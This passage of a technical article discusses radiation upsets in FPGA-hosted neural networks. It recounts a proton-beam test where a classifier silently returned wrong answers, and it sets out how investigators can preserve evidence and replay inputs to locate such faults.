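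Designers can avoid most configuration upsets by choosing a flash or antifuse chip. In the neutron-beam experiment in *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), a flash-based FPGA ran a neural network throughout without reloading, although the researchers still triplicated the control logic because radiation can also disturb registers. *Enabling Low-Latency Machine learning on Radiation-Hard FPGAs with hls4ml* (Govorkova, García Pardiñas and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to compile neural networks for radiation-hard chips using hls4ml.

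### Evidence after an accident

A fault can leave very little evidence, as a proton-beam test shows. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) ran an image classifier on an unprotected instruction-driven accelerator. The system classified ten images in random order, in blocks of 100, and reloaded the FPGA between blocks. Seven noticeable interruptions and two episodes of wrong answers without an interruption began while the beam was on. This timing suggests radiation was responsible but doesn't prove it, and at least one of the interruptions may have been an ordinary software failure.

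In the longer episode, the first 61 answers in a block were correct and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten images showed a bird. The program kept returning answers every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the system log showed no related error, and the memory test and power readings were normal. Only a comparison with the known answers revealed the problem.

Memon and colleagues could not find the cause. They had saved the predicted class but not the scores, the intermediate values or a readback of the configuration, and the scheduled reload then replaced much of the evidence. A damaged number in memory, a stuck accumulator or a faulty instruction stream could each have produced the same answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a configuration upset was the cause.

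An accident investigator could easily be in the same position. If the power failed, the wreckage may still hold the stored bitstream but not the configuration that was running at the time. Operators can prepare by recording the network's exact inputs and outputs and every error the scrubber finds. After a fault, the system should save a readback before reloading the chip, if it can do so safely.

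With those records, investigators can run the same inputs through the archived model and through a new chip loaded with the same bitstream.

| Result of the two replays | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| The model and the new chip both repeat the error | The training data and the requirements |
| The new chip repeats the error but the model does not | The conversion from model to circuit |
| Neither repeats the error | An upset or another physical fault |

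The last row needs care, because a signal that arrives too late only when the chip is hot, or a register value that nobody recorded, would give the same result. If the first row applies, recovering the HDL source from the chip would add little, because investigators already have the exact model and would still have to find out why it learned to give that answer.
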